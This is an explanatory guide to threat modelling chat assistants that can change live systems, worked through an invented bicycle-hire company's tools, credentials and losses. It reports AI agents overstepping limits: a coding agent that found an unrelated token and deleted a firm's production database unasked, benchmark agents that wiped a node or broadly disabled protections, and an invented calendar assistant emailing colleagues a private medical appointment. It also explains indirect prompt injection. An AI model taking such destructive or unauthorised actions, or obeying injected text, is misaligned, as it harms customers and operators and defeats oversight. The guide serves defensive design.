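# Threat modelling for chat assistants that can change live systems: what they can affect, who or what could misuse them, and which risks to accept

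## What a chat assistant with write access is, and what a threat model does

A chat assistant is a language model that people instruct in conversation and that can call tools on their behalf. The tools are functions in other software that can, for example, look up an order, issue a refund, reset a password or restart a service. An assistant has write access when it can change an organisation's operational state, meaning the live records, settings and services that the organisation's daily work depends on. A threat model for such an assistant is a written analysis of how it could change the wrong thing and what its owners intend to do about that.

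Write access makes an ordinary model failure more serious. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) points out that the same text can be harmless in a chatbot isolated from other systems and dangerous in a system that can write to a database. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a review of assistants for running networks and IT services, describes each level of autonomy by the tools that only read, the tools that write, and the checks that the assistant cannot bypass. It also separates proposing a change from executing it. An assistant that drafts a configuration change for an engineer to apply has less authority than one that applies the change itself. The evidence in the review is fairly strong for reading and diagnosis, but becomes much less complete as systems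 approach making changes. Because the review covers IT operations, this finding applies to a customer-service desk only by analogy.

An invented bicycle-hire company with 60,000 customers and 12 operations staff runs one chat assistant. Staff use it through an internal channel, where they act as its operators, the people who run the assistant and instruct it with staff rights. Customers use it through a web chat on the company's site. The assistant makes 500 changes a week across both channels, or about 26,000 a year. All the company's figures, here and later, are made up to illustrate the arithmetic and are not evidence about real firms. At this volume, a fault that spoiled one change in a thousand would leave staff with 26 wrong changes a year to find and undo.

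### From a message to a changed record

Suppose a customer writes in the web chat that the company charged her twice for one hire and asks for the second charge back. The chat application, which is ordinary software, assembles the model's context, which is all the text the model works from. The context holds the company's standing instructions, the conversation so far and a list of the available tools. According to Aalto University's course page *Function Calling and Tool Schemas*, each tool has a name, a description and a schema that sets out its parameters.

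The model then produces either a reply or a tool call. A tool call is a structured request, such as the function name "refund" with a hire number and an amount as its arguments. The request alone doesn't move any money. In OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, the model returns the tool call, the application runs the code, and the output goes back to the model.

The application runs the code using a credential, which is a key or account that the payment system recognises. In a set-up like this one, the credential belongs to the company, not the customer. The payment system receives a valid request from a known account, pays the money and changes the record.

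The result, perhaps a confirmation or an error, goes back into the context, and the model produces its next output from the longer text. Narasimha (2026) points out in *Containing the Autonomous Operator* that data one tool returns can therefore influence which tool the model calls next. In the refund case, the first call would probably only look up the hire. If that record contains a free-text note, the model then produces the refund call from text that includes the note.

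Ordinary software can stop the change at several points along this path. Before the model receives anything, the application can require a login and leave the refund tool off the list for visitors who have not logged in. Once the model has produced a tool call, the application can inspect and validate it before running anything, as Aalto University teaches its students. Checking only the format would not catch a refund to the wrong person, because that request can be correctly formatted. The useful checks compare the arguments with the company's records to confirm that the hire belongs to the logged-in customer and that she paid twice. The application can also hold the request until a member of staff confirms it.

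The system that keeps the record can also reject requests. Narasimha gives an example from Kubernetes, software that companies use to run their services on groups of machines. Its ordinary permissions can only allow or forbid an assistant to change how many copies of a service run. A rule that checks the content of the request can allow the change but block setting the number to zero, which would switch the service off. The Kubernetes server enforces that rule, so it still applies if somebody steals the assistant's credential and bypasses the application. For the hire company, the equivalent would be a limit inside the payment system on what the assistant's account may refund.

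None of these refusals exists until somebody builds it. An application that runs every well-formed tool call leaves the decision to the model.

### Why the model cannot do the refusing

A company can't rely on the model to refuse bad requests, although it often will, because of how language models work. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains this by comparison with an older attack. In SQL injection, someone types database commands into a field meant for data, such as a box on a web form. Parameterised queries prevent this by keeping the command separate from the user's input, so the database engine never interprets the input as a command. A language model has no such separation to enforce. It predicts the next token, a word or a fragment of one, from all the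 text so far, and it receives the company's instructions, the customer's message and the note in the hire record as one run of tokens.

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions its operator did not give. It is direct when the person in the chat types it, and indirect when it is in material the model reads. David C's example of the indirect kind is a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it for interview. Developers can train models to prioritise instructions, mark the untrusted parts of the context, or run detectors over it, and he accepts that some of these techniques make attacks harder. But he argues that they impose a distinction between instructions and other text that the underlying technology does not make, and that prompt injection may never be fully preventable. This is an expert's judgement, not a proof, but a company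 designing an assistant now has no guarantee that prompt injection can be prevented.

An injected instruction does harm because the assistant has authority that the instruction's writer lacks. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) named this problem. A confused deputy is a program that someone induces to use authority they lack themselves. Hardy's example, which he calls nearly true, took place in the late 1970s at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. To save the usage statistics it collected, the compiler had permission to write in its own directory, which also held the billing file. When a user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

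Hardy traced the loss to the compiler's two sources of authority, the user who ran it and the company that had licensed it. The compiler could not specify which authority it was using for each file. Tymshare first added a system call that let a program choose between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy came to favour capabilities, objects that both identify a file and grant the right to write to it. A user with no right to the billing file would have had no capability to supply. Hardy also noticed that the code was correct when its programmers wrote it, and became wrong when the company gave it the extra permission. Similarly, a web chat assistant that has been harmless for a year can become unsafe when someone adds a refund tool.

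Like the compiler, the hire company's assistant acts for whoever is typing but uses the company's credential. If both entrances lead to the same credential, a customer who persuades the model can do whatever that credential allows through the tools. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. Programmers can repair a compiler like Hardy's, but the owners of an assistant can only make its confusion rarer and less harmful. He describes the worst case as equivalent to giving the attacker direct access to the assistant's tools.

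*Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024), from the security firm NCC Group, turns this into a design rule. It advises architects to treat the model itself as a potential threat actor and to keep from it whatever they would keep from an attacker. Narasimha assumes that an attacker whose injection succeeds controls every later choice of tool and arguments. This assumption defines the worst case but does not estimate how often attacks succeed, and Narasimha reports no measurements.

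A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass from a less trusted party to a more trusted one. The hire company's web chat is an obvious one. Another lies between the hire records and the model's context, because customers may have written part of those records. The boundary between the model and the application that executes its tool calls is easy to miss, since both belong to the company. But the model's output may carry a stranger's instructions, so the application has to check it like any other outside input.

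### Four questions that organise the work

Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, reduces threat modelling to four questions. In another paper, he defines it as a collection of techniques for the proactive security analysis of systems, and says that the consensus methods in industry rest on these questions. He is assessing his own framework, but the questions are useful regardless because each one requires a specific piece of work.

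The first question is "What are we working on?" For a chat assistant, the answer is a list of everything it can change, with the credential that allows each change and the consequences if the change is wrong. The list must show what each credential actually allows, which may be more than its owner believes, as in the deletion at the software company PocketOS. Shostack prefers "working on" to "building" because it keeps a team focused on its current work instead of endlessly revising what already exists. The hire company's operations team would include the assistant, its two entrances and its tools, but not the internal workings of the payment provider's systems.

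To answer "What can go wrong?", the team lists the threats. For a chat assistant, these include mistakes by the operator or the assistant, people who misuse the chat itself, as in the takeovers of Instagram accounts, and attackers who plant text for the assistant to read. The list soon contains more threats than any budget can cover, so the team has to rank them. The *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), treats risk as a function of how likely an event is and how much harm it would do. Under the guide, each organisation chooses how to combine the two.

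Shostack deliberately words the third question, "What are we going to do about it?", to allow for responses other than fixing the problem. A team can mitigate, eliminate, transfer or accept a risk. The hire company could eliminate one threat by removing the refund tool from the web chat, or mitigate it by capping each refund. The risk that remains once the chosen controls are in place is the residual risk, and somebody with authority has to accept it knowingly. David C wants risk owners to understand that the residual risk will include prompt injection, whichever product they buy. If a system's security cannot tolerate that risk, he suggests, the system may not be a good use for a language model.

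Shostack says the question "Did we do a good job?" began as a largely mechanical check of whether the team had a diagram and had found some threats. For an assistant with write access, the question mainly means testing whether the controls work. The tests should come before anyone accepts the residual risk, because a control that fails may leave more risk than that person agreed to. The answer also goes out of date. NIST regards every risk assessment as valid only for a time. The Tymshare compiler, for example, became unsafe when it was given one new permission.

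### Who or what can start a harmful change

A threat source is anything that can start a harmful change: an attacker, a mistaken person, the model or a fault. NIST sorts threat sources into four classes, and the table adds examples from the hire company.

| Class | What belongs in it | Example at the hire company |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | People, groups, organisations or states that seek to exploit the organisation's dependence on its systems, insiders among them | A customer invents a double charge to obtain a refund |
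| Accidental | Users and administrators who make errors in their everyday work | An operator asks for a price change and forgets to name the station |
| Structural | Equipment, environmental controls or software that fail | A tool times out after paying, and the application sends the refund again |
| Environmental | Disasters and infrastructure failures outside the organisation's control | A telecommunications outage leaves a batch of price changes half done |

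NIST has analysts assess an adversary's capability, intent and targeting, but for accidents, failures and disasters it has them assess only the range of effects. That makes sense for a well-meaning operator, who has no intent to cause harm. The company needs to know how much a single mistake could affect.

A language model fits this four-class scheme from 2012 rather badly. Its errors are closest to the structural class, since they are software failures, but structural failures come from ageing, exhausted resources or conditions beyond the expected operating range. A model can misread a request under normal conditions with nothing broken. Narasimha puts such cases in a separate category, "benign failure", which covers harm from model error or a feedback loop with no adversary present.

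The honest operator belongs on the list because the damage does not depend on the motive. NIST gives the example of a server that goes offline, which could result from a denial-of-service attack, a malicious administrator, an administrator's error, a hardware fault or a power failure. Similarly, if every hire price at the bicycle company drops to zero, an outsider or a resentful employee could have arranged it, or an operator could have written "make the harbour station free today" and the model applied the change to all stations. Customers ride free in each case, but the controls differ. A login check or an injection detector does not stop a request that an authorised person makes in good faith through the proper channel.

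Lists that start from attackers tend to leave this person out. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang include an "insider or operator" among their attacker models, with abuses such as data theft and unsafe policy changes, but attacker models don't cover people who mean well. The hire company's 12 staff have staff rights and use the assistant daily, so each of them has many more chances to start a harmful change than a passing outsider. Conversation also adds a way to make mistakes. Bilal and colleagues observe that these systems combine interpretation and execution in a single flow, so an imprecise objective can lead to a change that affects availability. On an older administration screen, the operator would have picked the harbour station from a menu and looked at the price before pressing save.

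## Listing what the assistant can change and what each change could cost

An assistant's tool list shows what the model can request, but not what the payment system, the database and the hosting platform do when a request arrives. Those systems check the credential and never receive the tool's description. Copying the tool list out of the application is therefore the quickest way to list what an assistant can change, but it gives an incomplete answer. A developer could put the names and descriptions of the hire company's eight tools into a spreadsheet in ten minutes, and the spreadsheet would still leave out what those systems do.

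*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes software for running assistants that separates the actions a model can see from the operations it may perform on a given resource. A tool description can guide the model's choice, but it grants no authority. Zhang is concerned that an assistant could add tools to its own list and so gain powers nobody gave it. The distinction also matters because a credential can allow far more than any tool on the list requests. A credential's effective permission is what it actually allows, which may differ from what its owner believes it allows.

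The team therefore starts the inventory with credentials. It lists every key, token and account that the tools use, then looks for any others the assistant can reach. If a tool can read files or run commands, the team also has to search the configuration files, scripts and logs on the machine where the tool runs.

Someone then works out what each credential actually allows. Databases can usually list the rights of an account, and many cloud services show the scope of a token. The team should also try the credential on a test copy, by changing a record and deleting one, and check whether a credential meant for testing can open the live system. Zhang points out that a denial is evidence about only one action, and other routes to the same effect may remain open. For example, a database account that cannot delete a table may still be able to delete every row in it.

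The team turns to the tool list only after this step, matching each tool to its credential and noting whether customers or staff can reach it. Two tools that share a credential have the same effective permission, even if their descriptions differ.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. An AI agent deleted the company's live database on Friday 24 April 2026, a date given in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Cursor serves developers, not customers, but it has the same basic design as the hire company's assistant.

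PocketOS's founder, Crane, gives the fullest account of the agent's steps in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a post he wrote about 30 hours after the deletion. The AI Incident Database entry also draws on reporting. According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system where developers try changes before they go live. It ran into a credential that did not match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume (a unit of disk storage) at PocketOS's hosting provider, Railway, though nobody had asked it to delete anything.

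To do this, the agent needed a token for Railway's API, which programs use to send Railway requests. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. He writes that nobody at PocketOS knew it could also delete storage, and that they would never have stored it if they had known.

The agent sent one request, naming the operation "volumeDelete" and the volume's identifier. Railway's API accepted the token and deleted the volume, which held the production data, without asking for confirmation. Crane says the whole event took nine seconds. It also deleted the volume's backups. Railway states in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. The latest backup that Crane could restore was three months old.

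The next day, a Saturday, people arrived at rental counters to collect cars, and the firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers no longer had an account in the restored database, although the payment company Stripe was still billing them.

Within days, Railway published its own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He confirms that the agent found a token on the user's machine and that the API treated its request like one from any script. Until that week, he writes, deleting a volume through the API was immediate and irreversible, whereas customers who deleted one in Railway's web dashboard had 48 hours to undo it. He also says that Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer, and that the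 API call had made the ordinary backups look unavailable on screen. He does not say which copy Railway used for the recovery.

On 27 April Crane posted that Railway's chief executive had told him the data was back. Tom's Hardware, in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back* (2026), reported that the recovery appeared complete. Techzine reports that months of data could not be fully recovered. This matches Crane's first post but not the later outcome. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the deletion.

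Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether customers could limit a Railway token's authority. Crane says they could not, so every token had full authority. Abdelwahab says a token can cover a whole account, one workspace, one project, or one environment within a project. He adds that OAuth, a separate mechanism, lets outside applications act with permissions the user picks. PocketOS's token covered the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious.

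Even as Abdelwahab describes them, the ordinary tokens differ in how much of a customer's system they reach, not in which operations they allow. A token limited to staging would have protected the live data, but even a narrow token for managing live domains might have been able to delete a live volume. A team can miss this if its inventory records only "project token, correctly scoped".

Crane also asked the agent why it had made the deletion. The agent listed the rules it had broken and said it had guessed that a deletion in staging would affect only staging. This is weak evidence about the cause, because a model generates such an explanation after the fact, the same way it generates any other text. Whatever the cause, PocketOS could have discovered beforehand what made the deletion possible. Someone there could have found the token and tested its permissions, and could have read in Railway's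 documentation what happens to the backups.

### What to record for each credential

An inventory row needs enough detail for someone to estimate the damage from one wrong call. Five facts are usually enough:

- **Objects:** the records, settings and services that the credential can change, with a count where possible. "The email addresses of 60,000 customers" is more useful than "customer database".
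- **Environments:** the live, staging and test systems that the credential reaches.
- **Reversibility:** whether staff can undo the change, by what method, and how long that takes.
- **Detection time:** how long an error would go unnoticed, judged by the report, alarm or complaint that would reveal it.
- **Downstream effects:** the people and systems that act on the changed record before anyone corrects it.

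Together these give the blast radius, the amount of damage one wrong action can do before something stops it. For harm that continues until someone intervenes, a rough estimate is the loss per hour multiplied by the total hours needed to notice and undo the change. The full loss also includes repair costs and any damage that staff cannot undo.

The hire company rents out bicycles 1,500 times in a 15-hour day at an average of £4, so it takes £6,000 a day, or £400 an hour. Suppose the assistant sets every price to zero at opening time. Resetting the prices takes a few minutes, so nearly all the loss depends on how soon someone notices. The company loses £400 if a member of staff sees the error after an hour, and £6,000 if nobody looks until the takings report the next morning.

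The same deletion can be reversible through one interface and permanent through another, so reversibility is harder to establish than it looks. In *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), a Railway customer who had deleted the wrong volume through the API asked for the data back. A Railway employee replied, 11 days before the PocketOS deletion, that API deletions were immediate and permanent and that the 48-hour recovery window applied only to the dashboard. A team that had practised recovery in the dashboard would have written "can undo within 48 hours" in its inventory, which would have been wrong for deletions an assistant makes through the API.

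After PocketOS, Abdelwahab announced that all deletions through the API now had the 48-hour window too. Railway told sungkhum the same about volumes in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*. But on 18 June 2026 another customer deleted a live project through Railway's command-line tool, and support staff replied that command-line and API deletions were immediate and permanent (whoszsubham, 2026, *Accidentally deleted production project + Postgres*). The April change may have covered volumes but not whole projects, or the support reply may have described the old behaviour, and the thread does not settle which. Somebody should therefore test the undo on the interface the assistant uses and record the result and the test date in the inventory.

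Bilal and colleagues classify a repair as low-risk if there is a well-tested way to recover from it. They classify it as high-risk if it has long-lasting side effects or alters what the rest of the system assumes to be correct, such as a change to a database's structure or a broad change of policy. One tool can fall into both groups. They regard moving traffic away from a failed front-end server as generally low-risk if the server stores nothing, but changing which copy of a database is the primary can disrupt the order of writes or lose them. A "restart service" tool therefore needs a separate risk classification for each service it can restart.

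A change also becomes harder to reverse the longer it goes unnoticed. If a company keeps backups for 14 days and notices a wrong value after 30, every backup it still has contains the error.

### Write access that a tool list hides

At the hire company, the tool "run SQL" has the description "run a query for reports". SQL is the standard language for querying databases, but it can also change and delete records. Years ago, a developer gave the reporting account write access to every table, although the monthly report only needed to store its totals in a table of its own. The team discovers this when it lists the account's rights, and confirms it by changing a booking in the test copy. The tool's name and description don't reveal this access. An instruction such as "only read data" in the description influences what the model requests, but the database still carries out a deletion if it receives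 one.

An assistant can also change what it will read later. Many assistants store notes between conversations, and some can edit runbooks, the written procedures that staff follow when something breaks. These edits change only text, but they can affect later actions. If the assistant stores "refunds for the harbour station need no receipt", that note can affect refunds for months. Zhang lists an assistant's memory among the assets to protect, alongside files and credentials. An engineer who opens an edited runbook at three in the morning may also follow it without checking. Bilal and colleagues warn that tickets and runbooks can be stale, incomplete or malicious, and hold that they must not directly authorise privileged actions.

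Messages sent in the company's name can change what customers believe and do, as well as what is in the company's records. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026), which describes another system for running assistants, classes sending and publishing as irreversible side effects, along with deleting and overwriting. The company can send a correction, but the customer may already have acted on the first message. An assistant can cause this problem without an email tool, because its ordinary replies in the web chat are also messages from the company. If it tells a customer that she may keep a bicycle until Monday, the company loses a weekend's hire fee for that bicycle.

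Some read requests trigger automatic changes. When the hire company's assistant opens a customer's ticket, the service desk software marks the ticket as seen by staff and switches off the alarm for unanswered tickets. The tool's developer correctly classed the request as a read, but the software follows a rule written when only people opened tickets. To find such cases, the team can open one item through each "read" tool in the test system and compare the records, timers and queues before and after.

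### What there is to lose

An asset is anything whose loss, corruption or unavailability would harm someone. Most lists include money, bookings and running services, but other assets are easy to leave out, partly because no tool is named after them.

Staff act on what they believe about the system, so the accuracy of those beliefs is an asset. Bilal and colleagues define the working surface of an operations assistant as monitoring systems, log storage, tracing systems, configuration repositories, deployment pipelines, network controllers and ticketing systems. Four of these (monitoring, logs, traces and tickets) mainly hold information about what the system is doing. An assistant that closes a ticket too early or wrongly reports a service as healthy can mislead the people who would otherwise step in. At PocketOS, a false belief led Crane to restore a three-month-old copy, because the backups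 looked unavailable on screen when Railway had other copies at another site.

The change history records who changed what, when, and what the earlier value was. Without it, staff cannot tell which of 500 weekly changes was wrong or restore the old value. Jin and colleagues count its absence as a separate threat, which they call repudiation, where nobody can determine which tool call caused a failure. Zhang also protects the records that people need to explain or recover operations, but accepts that an administrator with direct database access can alter them. At the hire company, the reporting account can write to both the history table and the bookings.

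The inventory should have a separate row for backups, listing which credentials can delete them and what a restore requires. According to Railway's documentation, a backup can be restored only into the same project and environment, so deleting the whole project also removes the only place the backup can be restored.

On-call staff can stop an error only if they can log in, receive the alarm and reach the controls. An assistant can take away this ability without touching customer data, for instance by restarting the service staff use to sign in. It can also use up their attention, because someone who has just answered 40 of its requests has less time for an important one. Zhang includes interactions with people and limited resource budgets among the assets.

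Some losses would fall on people who never agreed to the risk. PocketOS chose its tools and the rental firms chose PocketOS, but the travellers at the counter that Saturday had made neither choice and had probably never heard of Cursor or Railway. The hire company's customers are in a similar position with their saved cards, home addresses and records of where they rode. The inventory should record who would bear each loss, since customers' losses don't appear in the company's accounts unless somebody adds them.

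The team can value an asset by estimating the lost income, staff time, compensation and other costs if it were wrong or unavailable for an hour, a day and a week. Some harms have no sensible price, and it is better to describe them in words than to enter a number nobody believes.

### Starting from assets or from attacks

A defender can also begin a threat model with known attacks and check whether each would work. *Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025) compares this with an approach that starts from assets. Its example of the attack-first approach is ATLAS, a framework from the organisation MITRE that sets out the steps of attacks on AI systems. The defender takes one attack, looks for weaknesses in the product that would permit each step, and repeats the analysis for the next attack. In the asset-first approach, the defender works through the weaknesses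 once and records how far each would let someone read or change an asset. The defender can then reuse that record when analysing new attacks.

The three authors, who work at Intel, argue that attack-first analysis scales badly because attacks multiply and defenders often cannot see inside the components they buy. Their method lets a defender write down an assumption about a bought component and reason from it. They are arguing for their own method, though they also see the existing frameworks as a natural complement to it.

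Another reason to start from assets when an assistant has write access is that harm may not involve an attacker. No attacker took part in the PocketOS deletion, so a search through known attacks could easily have missed it. But an asset list catches such a case only if the team knows the effective permissions. PocketOS believed that its token managed domains, and an asset list built on that belief would not have included the token in the row for the live volume. An asset list also does not show which threats are likely, so known attacks are still useful for checking what the team has missed.

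The paper's asset list needs an addition before an operations team can use it. It has eight types: inputs, outputs, explanations of outputs, datasets, model parameters, the criteria for validation and monitoring, the results of that validation and monitoring, and the settings used to build and train the model. These are all parts of an AI system, and a company that rents a model controls few of them. The list includes bookings, prices and money only indirectly, as things an output may affect.

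Its grades of access are more directly useful. They separate making arbitrary changes to an asset from contributing to it or influencing it. According to the paper, full control over a component usually gives weaker control over the whole. A customer of the hire company can write anything in a ticket, and so contributes to the text the model works from. The assistant can make arbitrary changes to a runbook, and so influences the engineer who follows it. An inventory with only "can write" and "cannot write" would list the customer as having no access.

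### The hire company's eight tools

The first four tools in the table are available in both the web chat and the staff channel, and the last four only in the staff channel. The final column gives the worst result of a single wrong call, before the company adds any controls. An hour of staff time costs the company £25.

| Tool | What its credential can change | Environments | Can staff undo it? | Unnoticed for | Who or what acts on the result | Worst single error |
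|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search bookings | Nothing; it can disclose up to 50 bookings per call | Live | No, a disclosure is permanent | Possibly for good | The model's next call; whoever reads the reply | 50 customers' trips shown to a stranger; £1,250 of staff time |
| Read ticket | The "seen" mark on any ticket, which switches off the overdue alarm | Live | Yes, in seconds, once someone knows | 3 days, until the customer writes again | The overdue alarm; the staff queue | A report of faulty brakes waits 3 days; possible injury, not priced |
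| Issue refund | Any payment from the last 180 days, up to its full amount | Live | No, the company must ask for the money back | Up to 31 days, until the monthly accounts check | The customer's bank; the accounts | £120, the price of an annual pass |
| Change contact email | Name, email and phone number of any of 60,000 customers | Live and test | The address, yes; hires made in the meantime, no | 10 days, until the customer cannot log in | Password resets, receipts and unlock codes | One account taken over; £450 charged to the customer for a lost bicycle |
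| Set price | Every price at all 40 stations | Live and test | The price, in minutes; hires already taken, no | Up to a day, until the takings report | Website, app, station screens, card charges | £6,000, one day's takings |
| Restart service | Any of 14 services, including the login that staff and customers share; it can also stop them | Live and test | Yes, in minutes; 2 hours if staff cannot log in | 5 minutes, until the monitor raises an alarm | Every service that depends on the stopped one | £800, two hours without hires |
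| Run SQL | Every table in the booking database, including the change history | Live and the reporting copy | By restoring the nightly backup, in 6 hours, for up to 14 days | Minutes for a deletion; 30 days or more for a wrong value | All the other tools, the reports and automatic renewals | £10,800 |
| Edit runbook | Any page of the staff wiki, including the notes the assistant reads | One wiki for live and test | The text, in minutes; what readers did because of it, perhaps not | Up to 90 days, until someone follows the page | On-call staff; the assistant | Up to £10,800, if the page leads someone to delete bookings |

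The estimate for "run SQL" assumes that the assistant deletes the bookings nine hours into the day. The company charges customers' cards overnight, so it loses the records of nine hours of uncharged hires, worth £3,600. Restoring the backup closes the service for the remaining six hours, which costs another £2,400. All 12 operations staff then spend two eight-hour days on repairs and complaints, and those 192 hours cost £4,800. The total is £10,800. This assumes that the backup works and that the reporting account cannot delete it, both of which the team has to check.

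The search estimate is based on one hour of staff time for each of the 50 customers. It doesn't include any fine or compensation, or the harm to someone when a stranger learns their regular route home.

A single wrong refund costs at most £120, but the same mistake can recur for up to 31 days before the monthly accounts check catches it. Ninety wrong refunds at £120 would cost as much as the deleted bookings. The team should therefore list the cost of one call and the detection time in separate columns, so that it doesn't overlook a small error that repeats when comparing it with a large one that happens once.

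Whoever controls a customer's new contact email can take over the rest of her account, because password resets go to that address. This makes the entry for contact emails more serious than it looks, even though it covers one customer and the £450 comes from her card rather than the company's account. Staff can use the change history to restore the old address, but this won't recover the bicycle. Until the address is restored, she won't receive the receipts that would have alerted her to the purchase.

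## Mistakes by the operator and by the assistant

Most of the losses in the hire company's inventory could happen without an attacker. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) uses the term "harmful misoperation" for cases where an agent turns a vague or partly observed goal into irreversible actions its user did not intend. OpenClaw is an agent program that people connect to their own files, browsers and accounts. The paper classifies risks but doesn't measure them. Its category covers only the agent's errors, so an operations team also has to plan for operators who give a clear instruction to do the wrong thing.

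### Four paths to an accident

**The operator asks for the wrong thing.** Suppose a hire from the harbour station should cost £4.50, but an operator working from last year's price sheet tells the assistant to set it to £3.50, and it does. A better model would make the same change, because the request is clear. An average station has 37.5 hires a day (1,500 hires across 40 stations), so the company loses £37.50 a day. The inventory's estimate that the takings report would reveal a price error within a day was for prices of zero at every station. A shortfall of £37.50 in daily takings of £6,000 is about 0.6%, which staff could overlook for months.

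**The operator asks for the right thing ambiguously.** "Take 50 off the harbour price" could mean 50 pence or 50 per cent, which would reduce a £4 price to £3.50 or £2. A colleague would probably ask which was meant. The model may ask too, or it may produce a tool call for either price, and both calls would pass a format check. Li and colleagues expect such errors especially when instructions are vague, when the agent can see only part of the system's state, or when a task has several dependent steps.

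**The assistant misreads the state of the system.** *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents broken computer systems to repair. One task came from a real incident at a university computing centre, where a rebuilt server no longer matched its entry in a central registry. Some agents saw that the registry marked the server "approved" and stopped without checking the cryptographic key behind that status, so the outdated entry and the fault remained.

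**The assistant does more than anyone asked in order to finish the task.** In other InfraBench tasks, a network fault had made a database node drop out of its group, and an agent wiped the node to force it to rejoin. When a single security profile blocked an installation, two other agents switched off that kind of protection broadly instead of dealing with that one profile.

To tell the paths apart after an accident, staff need a record of what the operator was trying to achieve, what she typed, the state the assistant had read, and the calls it made. On the first path, her words don't match her aim. On the second, they fit both her aim and the wrong call. On the third, the call would have been right if the system had been in the state the assistant had read. A call that the request didn't require points to the fourth. Some accidents combine two paths, as the PocketOS deletion probably did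 with the third and fourth.

The distinction affects what the company does next. Clearer tool descriptions may reduce ambiguous readings, but they won't correct an out-of-date price sheet.

### Finding the cases before they happen

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a safety engineering method used in aviation and other high-risk fields. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes four steps. First, the analyst lists the losses to avoid and the hazards, which are system states that could lead to those losses. Second, the analyst draws a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. Third, the analyst examines each control action, meaning a command from one part to another, and asks when it would be unsafe. Finally, the analyst looks for what could cause the unsafe actions.

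A control action can be unsafe in four ways. The controller may fail to give it when the system needs it, give it when it does harm, or give it too early, too late or in the wrong order. If the action has a duration, the controller may also stop it too soon or continue it too long. For an action with a value, such as a price, the analyst also considers whether the value could be too small, too large or in the wrong direction.

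The table applies the four ways to two of the hire company's tools.

| How the action is unsafe | "Set price" | "Restart service" |
|---|---|---|
| Not taken when needed | A free day at the harbour station ends and the assistant does not restore the £4 price; the company loses £150 a day | The service that unlocks bicycles hangs and the assistant leaves it alone; the company loses £400 an hour |
| Taken wrongly | The assistant changes all 40 stations instead of one, or raises a price that it should lower | The assistant restarts the shared login service during an unrelated fault, and staff cannot log in to fix either |
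| Too early, too late or out of order | Friday's higher price takes effect on Thursday, before customers have received notice | The assistant restarts the payment service during the overnight card run; some customers pay twice and others not at all |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | A batch of price changes stops after 22 of 40 stations, and the app and the station screens disagree | The assistant restarts a service every minute, although the service needs three minutes to start |

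The last row does not apply to a single price change, which happens instantly, but it does apply to a batch of 40, which takes time and can stop halfway. The first row is easy to forget because people tend to look for harm in what an assistant does. The £150 is 37.5 hires at £4 each, only 2.5% of a day's takings.

Leveson and Thomas want each unsafe action written as a statement that gives the controller, the type of error, the action, the context and the hazard. For the card run, the statement is "The assistant restarts the payment service while the overnight card run is in progress, which leaves charges duplicated or missing." The context is essential because an action that was always unsafe would not be in the design. It must describe the true state of the system, not the controller's belief about it. Writing "while the assistant believes that the card run has finished" would confuse the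 unsafe action with one of its causes. The statement also converts directly into a requirement that the assistant must not restart the payment service during a card run.

The team then looks for reasons the assistant might do it. Leveson and Thomas offer four. Equipment may fail, the rules for choosing an action may be flawed, another controller may have given an unsafe command, or the controller's picture of the system may be wrong. That picture can be wrong because the controller gets false information, misinterprets true information, gets information late, or is never given it. The last applies at the hire company, where none of the eight tools shows whether a card run is active, so the assistant would have to infer it from the time of day. The team has found this gap before any accident and can fill it.

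A correct command can also cause harm if something goes wrong on the way to the system, as when the application repeats the refund after a timeout. The analyst can use the same worksheet to cover attackers by asking whether somebody could bring about each cause on purpose.

STPA treats people as controllers, so an operator's request to the assistant is a control action and can be unsafe in the same four ways as any other. A list of only the assistant's errors would omit cases where an operator fails to tell the assistant that a promotion has been cancelled, or asks for a restart while a colleague is already repairing the service by hand.

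The method can create a lot of work. According to *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), even a small system with five components and 20 control actions can yield 80 unsafe actions and 320 scenarios explaining them. With eight tools and four ways each could be unsafe, the hire company has 32 questions about the assistant, and more about the operators, so it makes sense to start with the tools where a single error could do the most harm. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) reports that language models worked through a similar checklist effectively, and leaves people to review the results. "Run SQL" needs different treatment because it can run thousands of different commands. The team can ask the questions about each class of command, such as deleting rows or changing a table's structure, or replace the tool with narrower ones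 if the list of classes is too long.

Reviewing each tool separately also misses harm that comes from using them together. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes an invented calendar assistant that resolves clashes and notifies the people affected. A user books an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The assistant moves the meeting as agreed, then emails details of the appointment to the user's colleagues. It had permission to read the calendar and send the email, and both tools worked.

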